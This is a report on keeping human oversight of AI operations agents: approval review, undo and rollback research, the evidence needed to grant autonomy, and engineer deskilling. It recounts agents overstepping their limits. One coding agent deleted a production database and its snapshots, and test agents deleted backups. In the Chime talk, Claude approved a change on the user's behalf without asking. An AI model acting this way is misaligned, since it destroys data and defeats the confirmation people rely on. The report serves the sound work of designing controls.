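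An engineer woken by an agent's proposal usually reads the agent's explanation before forming their own view of the failure. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, but that they help when checking the advice is easier than solving the problem alone. A request to roll back a release could therefore show the error rate before and after the release, next to the rate for replicas still running the older version, so that the engineer could check the agent's claim in a few seconds.

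People rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. An approval page could show the symptoms and have the engineer choose between a restart, a rollback and moving traffic before it reveals the agent's choice. This would take extra time in an outage, so it would suit drastic actions better than routine restarts.

### Missing evidence from operations teams

There is little published evidence on how well on-call engineers review an agent's proposals. Anthropic's testers were doing coding tasks, and the 80 participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Google's white paper warns that a large volume of AI-written code will tire reviewers and lead to "rubber-stamping", but it doesn't report how often engineers reject AI Operator's wrong proposals. Microsoft hasn't published that figure for its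 agent either.

False alarms may make the problem worse. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they often lead people to stop using an automated aid, so an engineer who has received dozens of needless requests might ignore the one that matters until it expires. Customers would then face a longer outage rather than the effects of a wrong change. A log of only approvals and rejections would omit the ignored request, so Elastic recommends also tracking how long requests wait for an answer.

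A team can measure its own catch rate by slipping wrong proposals into practice incidents, much as Anthropic did with its testers, but a precise estimate would take many proposals. If engineers caught 14 out of 20, the measured rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to show whether requiring approval is worthwhile in the invented example.

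## Can an agent's changes be undone?

Reviewers miss some wrong actions, so a team also needs a way to *undo* them, which means reversing changes the agent itself made. How much an undo can repair depends on the action and on what the team saved beforehand.

### Exact reversal and compensation

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. If a condition fails, the agent may still be able to *compensate* by taking a further action that leads to an acceptable result at a known cost. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, though both entries stay on the customer's statement. Other mistakes take a person or an unpredictable amount of work to repair, and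 some are irreversible.

For a payment service, these distinctions work out roughly as follows:

| Action | Can the agent reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| change a setting | yes, if it saved the old value | purchases that failed in the meantime |
| restart a replica | no, but the replica normally comes back by itself | lost memory contents and interrupted requests |
| update rows in a database | yes, if it saved the old values | decisions based on the wrong values |
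| delete a table or a volume | only from a copy | the loss of anything written since the copy |
| charge a customer twice | it can compensate with a refund | both entries on the statement |
| send an email | no, it can only send a correction | whatever the recipient did after reading it |

Taken literally, the third condition means that almost no change to a live service can be exactly reversed, because the change affects customers immediately. When engineers call such a change reversible, they usually mean that they can restore the system, regardless of what happened to users in the meantime.

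Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that can change something, they labelled 31 exactly restorable and 115 irreversible. These are draft labels, and people can reasonably disagree about them. With suggestions from an AI model, Sufi later rated a sample that included all 31 "exactly restorable" tools and put only two tools in that class. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A team therefore has to classify an action for its own system instead of relying on the tool's name.

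For a task with many steps, engineers can use a *saga*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits the task into small transactions, each with an operation that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system can run the compensations for the first three. Teams can also restrict what an agent may do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) allows a remediation agent only seven actions, such as restarting a service or draining its traffic, and requires explicit approval for any that can't be safely reversed.

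### Snapshots, delayed deletion and backups

A command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and all its rows. No preparation can reverse an email or a payment, so CoAgent marks those tools as unrecoverable and delays calls to them until the agents ahead of the caller in CoAgent's order have finished.

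In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested what happens without a *snapshot*, a copy of a system's state at one moment. They wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row, and ran them on four widely used databases. Without preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data. After the researchers set up a minimal backup from each vendor's instructions, none of the mistakes did. The backup was always fresh and complete, so the result shows that the instructions work, but a backup from the previous night would still lose a day's orders.

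Databases can also cancel a group of commands before making their changes permanent, or *committing* them. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete a table inside such a group, cancel the group and get the table back. MySQL commits automatically before it deletes the table, so cancelling the group does not restore it. An agent that treats MySQL like PostgreSQL could lose a table.

Some databases protect data by default. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. When Kaya and colleagues let small AI models work on Cassandra, the models destroyed protected data in 83 trials, and the researchers could recover everything in 82. ClickHouse uses *delayed deletion*, hiding a deleted table at first and erasing it later. By default, an engineer has eight minutes to restore the table. That is too short for many teams. The Kiro team's triage agent, for example, takes 13.6 minutes to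 complete a typical investigation. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people a realistic chance to notice a deletion. ClickHouse's delay also covers only whole tables, so it doesn't help if an agent deletes rows.

A backup is useless if the agent deletes it too. In the same trials, 392 runs with default permissions ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original. In 154 of those, the task told the agent to remove everything except certain tables, which did not include the backup. In the other 61, the agent had to free disk space and chose the backup as the easiest thing to remove. A remediation agent that responds to a full disk could make the same choice.

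Kaya and colleagues also describe an incident at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. A coding agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems, with an outdated record of what existed. The agent deleted the production database along with its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later because AWS's support staff had another snapshot. The data at PocketOS and Replit also survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach. A team can arrange this by keeping backups in a separate account and giving the agent no credentials for it.

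Even a successful restore may not undo every change. In the tests on MySQL and its close relative MariaDB, the backup covered only the application's data, so an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created was still there after the restore. An engineer would have to check the list of users separately.

### Undoing a change without erasing later work

Suppose an agent raises the payment service's timeout from 2 seconds to 10, and ten minutes later an engineer changes it to 5. If the agent then restores the snapshot it took before its change, the timeout returns to 2 and the engineer's change is lost. It is safer for the agent to restore the old value only if the current value is still 10, and otherwise to ask a person.

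Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on files and databases. Restoring a whole file erased every later edit by other people. A program that compared three versions of the file could remove the agent's change and keep a later one if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it made no change to the file if both were on the same line. In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo its creation also deleted the row. The database then looked the same as it had at the start, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect undo.

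Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, had designed a system for this problem long before AI agents. They cite studies that blame human operators for roughly 20% to 50% of outages, and wanted to give those operators something like the undo function in a word processor. Their prototype ran on an email server and worked in three steps:

1. *Rewind* restores everything on the server's disks to a point before the mistake.
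2. *Repair* lets the operator change anything that might prevent the problem from happening again.
3. *Replay* runs the users' later actions again on the repaired server.

If an operator installs a faulty spam filter, messages may disappear for hours before anyone notices. Restoring a backup brings back the old filter but loses all mail that has arrived since the backup. Replay delivers that mail again through a working filter.

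The system rewinds by restoring an earlier copy of the stored data, because the fault may have damaged the data in ways nobody understands. Restoring the later data too would bring back the damage, so the system replays what users intended. A program in front of the server records each request in a form such as "delete this message", and after the rewind the server carries out the requests again. The log for days or weeks of use fitted on one disk.

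However, people still remember what they saw before the rewind. For example, the repaired filter might remove a message that someone has already read. Brown and Patterson's system detects such contradictions and runs code written for each application to compensate for them. This problem would be harder for a payment service, because a careless replay could charge customers again.

The prototype also relied on conditions that many production services lack. All requests passed through one point in a standard format, and the whole service could be rewound together. Brown and Patterson expected services that share data among several machines to need more sophisticated techniques.

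### Stratus's no-regression rule

Kubernetes makes a more limited undo practical. An agent that changes a service's declared state can undo the change by resubmitting the old declaration. Stratus, the research agent that also appears in SREGym's results, uses this to try a repair, measure the result and reverse the repair if it made things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) calls the rule behind this *transactional no-regression*.

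The rule needs a number for how bad the system's state is. Stratus calculates the severity µ of a state s as

µ(s) = w₁ × |A| + w₂ × |V| + w₃ × |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service agreements (promises to customers about performance), and |L| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for instance, four alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

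The rule also makes three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- An undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- A repair plan contains at most K commands. Stratus sets K to 20.

Before it starts a plan, Stratus records the current state as a *checkpoint*. It then executes the commands in order and measures severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, it commits the plan, which means that it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes the whole plan. Two of the paper's examples show both outcomes:

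| Plan | Commands | Severity | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move work off a machine | close the machine to new work, remove its replicas, start replicas elsewhere | 12 → 18 → 9 | commit | 9 |
| install a new version, which is faulty | stop all replicas, change the version, start three replicas | 15 → 24 → 30 | undo | 15 |

In the first plan, severity rises to 18 partway through, presumably because the old replicas have stopped and the new ones are not ready. Stratus allows this because it compares severity only at the start and end of the plan. If it stopped at the first rise, it would have abandoned a good repair. In the second plan, severity ends at 30, so Stratus restores the old version and number of replicas, which should return severity to 15.

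The limit on commands keeps each plan small enough to reverse and prevents one agent from locking out the others for long, but a very low limit makes repairs impossible. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved none of AIOpsLab's problems in 3 steps and about 54% in 10. Agents gained little from more than 15 steps.

### The stack of changes and the proof

To undo a plan, Stratus keeps a *stack*, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first. Before each change, it adds the command and the current state of the object the command will affect. If a plan changes the payment service from version 7 to version 8 and then to version 9, the stack holds version 7 with version 8 on top. Undoing the plan restores version 8 and then the original version 7. Restoring them in the opposite order would leave the service on version 8.

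The stack covers only objects the agent changed, so an undo doesn't affect the rest of the system. Stratus blocks commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a whole *namespace*, a named group of Kubernetes objects. It can also replace a dangerous command with a recoverable one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Its detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

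Chen and colleagues prove that severity, as measured between plans, never exceeds its level b at the moment Stratus detected the failure. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that no step can make it false:

1. At the start, severity is b.
2. Suppose it is now at most b. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same, so severity is still at most b.
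3. If a plan commits, its final severity is no higher than its starting severity, which was at most b.
4. If Stratus undoes a plan, it restores the starting state exactly, and that state's severity was at most b.

Every possible step therefore keeps severity at or below b. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent makes progress, because Stratus can commit a plan that leaves severity unchanged. With the weights above, it would keep a plan that clears three alerts but takes down one machine, since the two effects cancel out.

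### How much undo helped in tests

Chen and colleagues published their results in May 2025. They ran three versions of Stratus with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 69.2% | 812 seconds |
| retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds |
| one attempt | 2 of 13 | 15.4% | 73 seconds |

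Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed repair. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs made the system progressively harder to fix. With 13 problems, each one changes the success rate by almost 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 39% to 91% with undo and 5% to 54% for retrying without it. All versions faced the same problems, so a net gain of six solved problems is probably more than luck, but the true gain could be quite different.

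The same comparison on ITBench showed no benefit from undo. Stratus solved 9 of 18 problems with or without it, and 2 of 18 with a single attempt. It could pass eight of the nine with repeated restarts, which left little to reverse. Many of its other mistakes, such as naming a program version that doesn't exist, were easy to spot and correct on the next attempt. Undo seems to matter most when a failed repair damages something that the next repair depends on.

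GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models get more repairs right. In Clark and colleagues' SREGym tests, Claude Code, which didn't use Stratus's undo system, ended almost as many failures as Stratus did with the same model, and more when there was noise. The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo, but it gives no sign of a benefit close to the threefold gain from 2025. Stronger models still make failed attempts, so undo may still limit the harm from the first attempt, even if it raises the success rate less than it once did.

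### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers severity only between plans, but customers also use the service while a plan is running. In the example where severity goes from 15 to 30 and back, customers experience the 30. Suppose a plan stops a partly working service at its first command, and each of its 20 commands takes ten seconds. The service is then down for 200 seconds, or 7.7% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. Stratus may retry nine times, so it could fail this way ten times and use 77% of the budget. The proof would still hold, because the rule limits the number of commands in a plan but not how long they take or how much harm they do while the plan is running.

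Traffic can also change severity while the agent works. A repair that would lower severity from 12 to 9 might coincide with a surge in customers that adds 5. Stratus would then measure 14 and undo a good repair. If traffic fell instead, Stratus might keep a harmful repair. The part of the proof that covers reading has the same weakness, since a live system can get worse while every agent is only reading from it. Restoring the old settings also doesn't always restore the old severity. If a failed repair sets off a storm of retries, the overload can continue after the undo.

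Stratus's lock allows one writer at a time, but it applies only to Stratus's own agents. On-call engineers, automatic scaling and other companies' agents can still make changes. If an engineer corrects a Deployment while Stratus is changing it, an undo could overwrite the correction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes no concurrent writers and provides no way to coordinate them.

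Severity also leaves out some kinds of harm, including lost data. Suppose a disk is full and the agent deletes last year's payment records to make space. The alert clears, severity falls and Stratus commits the plan. Stratus tries to block destructive commands, but Chen and colleagues concede that its rules may not catch them all. They also argue that undo protects against side effects that don't immediately raise an alert, such as a wrong setting. But a side effect that doesn't raise severity can't trigger an undo, so Stratus reverses it only if it undoes the plan for some other reason.

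Finally, some effects reach outside the system. If a repair makes the payment service send 5,000 receipts again, restoring every Kubernetes object won't recall them. Chen and colleagues write that perfect undo remains difficult in practice because of data inside applications and interactions with outside systems, and that some operations need compensating actions. The guarantee therefore holds only if the undo is exact. Stratus can come close to that for a Deployment's settings, but not for everything a production service does.

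### Holding back external effects

One way to deal with effects that leave the system is to delay them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program applies file changes to a separate copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages and other external actions in an *outbox*. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task, including how information passed between steps. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

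In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the summary may contain the key. Cordon can stop the message because it is still in the outbox. An unprotected agent caused a harmful effect in all 45 risky tasks tested. Methods based on existing defences prevented 14 of these effects, and Cordon prevented all 45. Its developers designed the tasks around the risks it addresses, so its success rate could be lower elsewhere.

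This approach suits a remediation agent's messages and tickets better than its repairs. Restarting a copy of the payment service doesn't help customers who use the real one, so the agent eventually has to act on production. Once Cordon has released an external effect, it can only record the effect and support compensation.

### Restoring the agent as well as the system

An agent also keeps a record of its own steps, which an undo may leave out of date. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's record and its files to the same moment. The agent chooses which checkpoint to return to and writes a note about what went wrong, which it keeps after the rewind.

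On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding both the agent's record and the files raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the record but not the files lowered it to 43.9%. An agent that has forgotten changes that are still in place apparently does worse than one that carries on without rewinding. Removing the note reduced success to 51.2%, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

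In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent without rewinding tried to recreate the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another method restarted the whole task, which recovered the files but lost the finished repair. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the wrong command and completed the task. But AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder and can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. For production, its results support the principle of restoring the agent's state and its environment together more than they support the tool itself.

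A restored agent can also repeat an irreversible action. Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery, calculates this key from the task, the tool and its inputs. But a language model may word its request slightly differently the second time, which produces a different key. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a system that doesn't record which effects were irreversible can send a payment again after a restore. AgentRewind avoids repeating the steps before its checkpoint by reading their results from a log, but the agent can still repeat steps it took after the checkpoint.

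Undo also doesn't correct the reasoning behind a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. According to that analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An agent that mistakes a lost cache for a rise in demand needs new evidence as well as a clean system before it tries again.

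### Recovery outside the laboratory

Public reports of recovery are much less encouraging than the benchmarks. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, used AI agents to collect and classify 128 reports of people using recovery features in coding agents and similar programs, and checked the results himself. Of these reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Of the 15 reports about undo and rollback features, one described a full recovery. In one failure, an undo command also removed the user's unsaved work. In another, the undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

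These figures aren't failure rates, because 98 of the reports rest only on GitHub issues, which people usually open when something breaks. But the reports show problems that a laboratory test can easily miss, such as later work by other people and changes by a second agent. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

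Hapuarachchi also found that none of the 38 working systems offered compensation for an agent's external effects, although several research prototypes did. An agent's developers can't fix this alone, because the outside services have to cooperate. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that such services accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it on to any other service they call, and reverse all changes linked to that identifier on request. The services would also carry out a change only if the data the agent had read were still current, which would have stopped the outdated plan in the AWS outage of October 2025.

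## How much evidence justifies removing the approval step?

Azure SRE Agent customers can turn off its approval step by changing a setting, but it is harder to know when that is safe. The approval period can also serve as a test, because the team can check each action the agent proposes. After that, teams usually remove the approval step for one kind of action at a time. For example, they might let the agent restart web servers without approval but still require approval for rollbacks.

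### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide this process into five levels. Their table and their text don't quite match. The table has a function called "Mitigate" where the text has "Approval", and it automates monitoring at L0, where the text leaves everything to people. The version below follows the text:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | What it takes to reach the level |
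|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | nothing | investigate, approve and carry out every change | |
| L1, assisted | monitors, investigates and suggests | approve and carry out changes | engineers have the tools and use them |
| L2, partial autonomy | also carries out changes | approve each plan first | confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3, high autonomy | also approves limited actions in well-defined situations | handle new kinds of failure that need several steps | high precision and reliability, with strong safety controls |
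| L4, full autonomy | plans a series of actions and adapts it until the system is stable | no routine part | the ability to manage complex failures from start to finish |

Moving from L2 to L3 removes the approval gate. Google treats L2 partly as a temporary stage in which engineers learn whether the safety checks work. It asks for stricter evidence when an unsupervised action could do more harm. An agent can be at several levels at once. AI Operator, for example, is at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents.

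Before an agent reaches L3 for a given situation, Google requires it to show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against answers that human experts have verified. Google hasn't published the success rate or number of incidents it requires.

### How Google tests its agents

To test an agent on past incidents, Google needs to know what the right response was. The evidence is usually scattered across chat messages, notes and command histories. A program called IRM-Analyzer uses language models to assemble it into a timeline of what the engineers did, which tools they used and which explanations they considered.

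These timelines feed test sets with three levels of label quality. Automatic rules produce *bronze* labels, and human experts verify *gold* ones. Programs also produce *silver* labels, but Google calibrates them against the gold set and requires a minimum quality. Engineers regularly add gold labels by reviewing a varied sample of incidents.

Wrong labels make a good agent look bad. If an agent proposes the right action 98% of the time but 10% of the bronze labels are wrong, it will match only about 88% of the labels. Wrong labels can also make an agent's score too high, which is more dangerous. This happens when the labelling rules and the agent make the same mistake, such as naming a restart whenever memory is high.

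Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and code grades the proposed mitigation. The code accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, including details such as the program and version. For example, if engineers rolled the payment service back to version 41, the code rejects both "roll back" and "roll back to version 42". This standard is sensible for an agent that will run the command itself, but it also rejects different actions that would have worked.

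The gold answers can be wrong too. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, Google's system suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, just as reviewers approve wrong commands. Even a correct record of what engineers did doesn't prove that their actions ended the failure, since some failures end by themselves. Replaying an old incident can't show whether they did, so the team also needs results from live incidents, which it can collect at L2.

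### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has restarted servers 300 times without a failure. If the restarts are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 successes in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They give it for more than 30 cases; for fewer, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is better. By that formula, even if the 17 faults in SREGym-Lite were a random sample of real incidents, a perfect score on them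 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same calculation to agents and argues against granting autonomy after a flat ten successes. Ten clean trials leave a bound of 26%, so a flawless agent and one that gets a quarter of its actions wrong could both produce that record. The number of trials should instead depend on the failure rate the team can tolerate for that kind of action. If the agent proposes the action 50 times a month, the wait is as follows:

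| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 years |

For a restart, a team could reasonably stop somewhere in the first two rows. In the earlier invented example, where the delay for approval costs $1,200, the approval step stops being worthwhile when fewer than 1.7% of proposals are wrong. Showing that takes about 175 clean trials, or about 1,750 if a wrong action costs $1 million instead of $100,000. No company will ever collect enough trials for deleting a database, so removing approval there would need another justification, such as a tested backup that the agent can't reach.

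The team can continue the test after a failure, but it then needs more trials to support a bound of 1%: 473 with one failure and 628 with two. It should decide beforehand how many trials to run. If it instead starts again after every failure until it gets 300 clean trials in a row, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and will eventually pass.

A low failure rate per action can still mean many failures in total. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% upper bound on the failure rate, which takes about 600 trials without a failure to establish. If the true rate equals that bound, 1,000 unattended actions will cause five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

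### When the calculation fails

The bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the cases the agent will handle alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes this condition explicit in a method for deciding which of an AI system's answers may be released without review. Experts mark a set of pilot answers, and the method chooses the rule that releases the most answers while keeping their error rate below a limit. It assesses each rule using only the answers that the rule would have released. Meta is prudently starting with supervised actions in business hours, but a clean record from those quieter hours would be weak evidence about restarts at the evening peak, when the other replicas have less spare capacity.

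Choosing the rule and testing it on the same cases creates another bias. Suppose a team tries 20 rules for when its agent may act alone, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and checks each on 100 cases. If the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one rule will have a perfect record by luck. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore tests the selected policy again on cases that were not used to select it.

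The approval step can make an agent's record look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 320 proposals, engineers reject 20 as wrong, and the 300 they approve all work. Counting only the approved actions gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the agent was wrong in 20 of 320 cases, or about 6%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that such a clean run is evidence about the reviewer. The team should count every wrong proposal as a failure, including those that engineers rejected.

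Incidents come in clusters. If a bad release makes 30 replicas hang and the agent restarts them all successfully, the team has seen it handle one failure, even though the log contains 30 restarts. Ten such nights produce 300 successful restarts, but if each night counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

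Finally, the record describes only the agent and system that produced it. A new model may choose differently from the same evidence, and a new cache may make a restart slower and riskier. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* puts model changes and any increase in autonomy in its highest risk class, which requires automated tests and approval from a technical lead and a business owner. If a team needs six months of trials, a better model will probably be available before they end. Running the new model on stored incidents can quickly show where its proposals differ from the old model's, so the team can concentrate its live trials on those cases.

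### One action on one kind of target

Suppose 280 of an agent's 300 clean restarts were of web servers and 20 were of databases. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for all restarts together, but 14% for databases alone. A team that removed approval for all restarts on this evidence would be judging database restarts mostly by web server restarts, even though databases take longer to start and can lose more data.

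Clark and colleagues found the same kind of variation in diagnosis and repair, with much lower success rates on hardware faults and metastable failures than on familiar problems. An overall score would hide this variation, so the permission to act alone should name both the action and the class of targets, for example "restart one replica of a web service that keeps no data in memory, if at least eight others are healthy".

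Narrow classes make the evidence more relevant but slower to collect. If the payment service needs ten restarts a month, collecting 300 trials takes two and a half years. Pooling its restarts with those of 19 similar services that each need as many reduces this to six weeks, but the pooled evidence is valid only if the services respond alike. Engineers have to judge that from how the services work, because the pooled count can't show it.

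### Withdrawing autonomy

When Google's Actus sends a risky plan to a person, it moves AI Operator from L3 to L2 for that one action. The Red Button can revoke L3 for every agent at once.

A team also needs a rule for withdrawing autonomy for longer periods. Requiring approval again after any failure is safe, but it will often restrict an agent whose failure rate is acceptable. For example, if that rate is 0.5%, the agent has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 300 actions. The team might instead withdraw autonomy immediately after a failure that harmed many customers, but only after a set number of minor failures. When the model, the tools or the target changes, the team should suspend autonomy until new tests are complete.

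AWS recommends checking quality continuously after a change goes live, automatically restoring the earlier version of the agent if quality falls below a threshold, and testing that rollback every quarter. But without the approval step, no reviewer judges each action, so the failure rate is harder to measure. A needless restart looks like a success if the service is healthy afterwards. Unless someone keeps reviewing a random sample of the agent's actions, the team will notice only the failures that customers report.

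### What the logs must record

Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the explanations they considered, why they chose an action and how confident they were in that action. Actus separately records the actions carried out. Each agent's record must be complete and unalterable so that a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent did.

Because an agent's stated reasons may be wrong, the log should include the data it received and the exact commands it sent. To calculate a failure rate, a team also needs some less obvious details:

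- the version of the model, its instructions and its tools, to show which trials still count
- proposals that engineers rejected or that expired
- the state of the target before the action, and again hours later
- the person who approved the action, or the rule that allowed it without approval

The last of these can be hard to establish. *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk by Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, describes a user who asked Claude to add a translation to some software and to confirm before making the change. Claude gave the work to a second agent. When that agent was ready, Claude approved the change on the user's behalf, and the change caused an incident. A log that recorded only "approved" would not have shown that nobody had asked the user.

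### Whether engineers lose their skills

An agent at L3 handles routine incidents and passes the rest to a person. Suppose a service has 60 incidents a year, split evenly among six engineers, so each handles ten. If the agent resolves 80% of the 60, each engineer handles two a year, both of which the agent couldn't resolve.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to artificially preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the growth of the systems. Google is preparing for up to four times as much new code and wants to hold its operating costs steady. In their view, engineers should move from repairing services to designing the limits on agents, checking the gold labels and supervising how agents behave. A similar shift has already happened in programming. As Reed remarks, hardly anyone writes assembly code (the low-level instructions for a processor) now that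 compilers produce it. The comparison is limited, however, because an agent may hand a difficult incident to a person partway through, while a compiler doesn't leave a difficult program for a person to finish in assembly.

The classic argument on the other side comes from industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest. Operators then have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which demands more skill than normal work, but they have had less practice and lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. has no such period. Great Circle (2026) similarly writes that a software engineer who no longer investigates a service may have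 a six-month-old picture of it.

Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls failing to acquire a skill *never-skilling* and losing one *deskilling*. The recent evidence for never-skilling is better than the evidence for deskilling.

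In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67% for those without one. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill closest to incident work. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did much better than those who had it write or fix the code, though these subgroups were tiny. The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasts.

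In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled experiment, which had 585 participants, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% in the control group. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect differences between the people in them. Solving fraction problems is also very different from running production services, and the effect appeared within 15 minutes, which suggests a loss of effort or momentum as much as a loss of skill.

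The evidence on whether experienced people lose skills comes mainly from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

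A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no significant loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also kept performing colonoscopies while the AI flagged possible polyps. An engineer whose agent repairs a service overnight gets no practice at all, so the effect might be stronger in on-call work.

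The disagreement is partly about which skill matters. Google can probably manage if its engineers forget the command for moving traffic. Bainbridge separates such manual skills from the knowledge needed to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, which people develop by acting on a system and seeing the result. Google's plan also depends on that knowledge, because an engineer who can't tell a lost cache from a rise in demand can't check a gold label or write a safety rule that distinguishes the two. Palcuie, who is familiar with that mistake, also warns that relying too much on AI may weaken engineers' skills, according to daily.dev.

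Practice can replace some of the lost experience. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) recommends simulated incidents and game days, in which a team deliberately breaks a system and repairs it. Bainbridge cautions that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also suggests that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. For the service with 60 incidents a year, engineers could handle six routine ones without the agent. If all six were total outages and each lasted ten minutes longer, the extra hour would use 11% of the year's error budget for a 99.9% target. Each engineer would get only one extra incident, so most of the practice would have to come from simulations.
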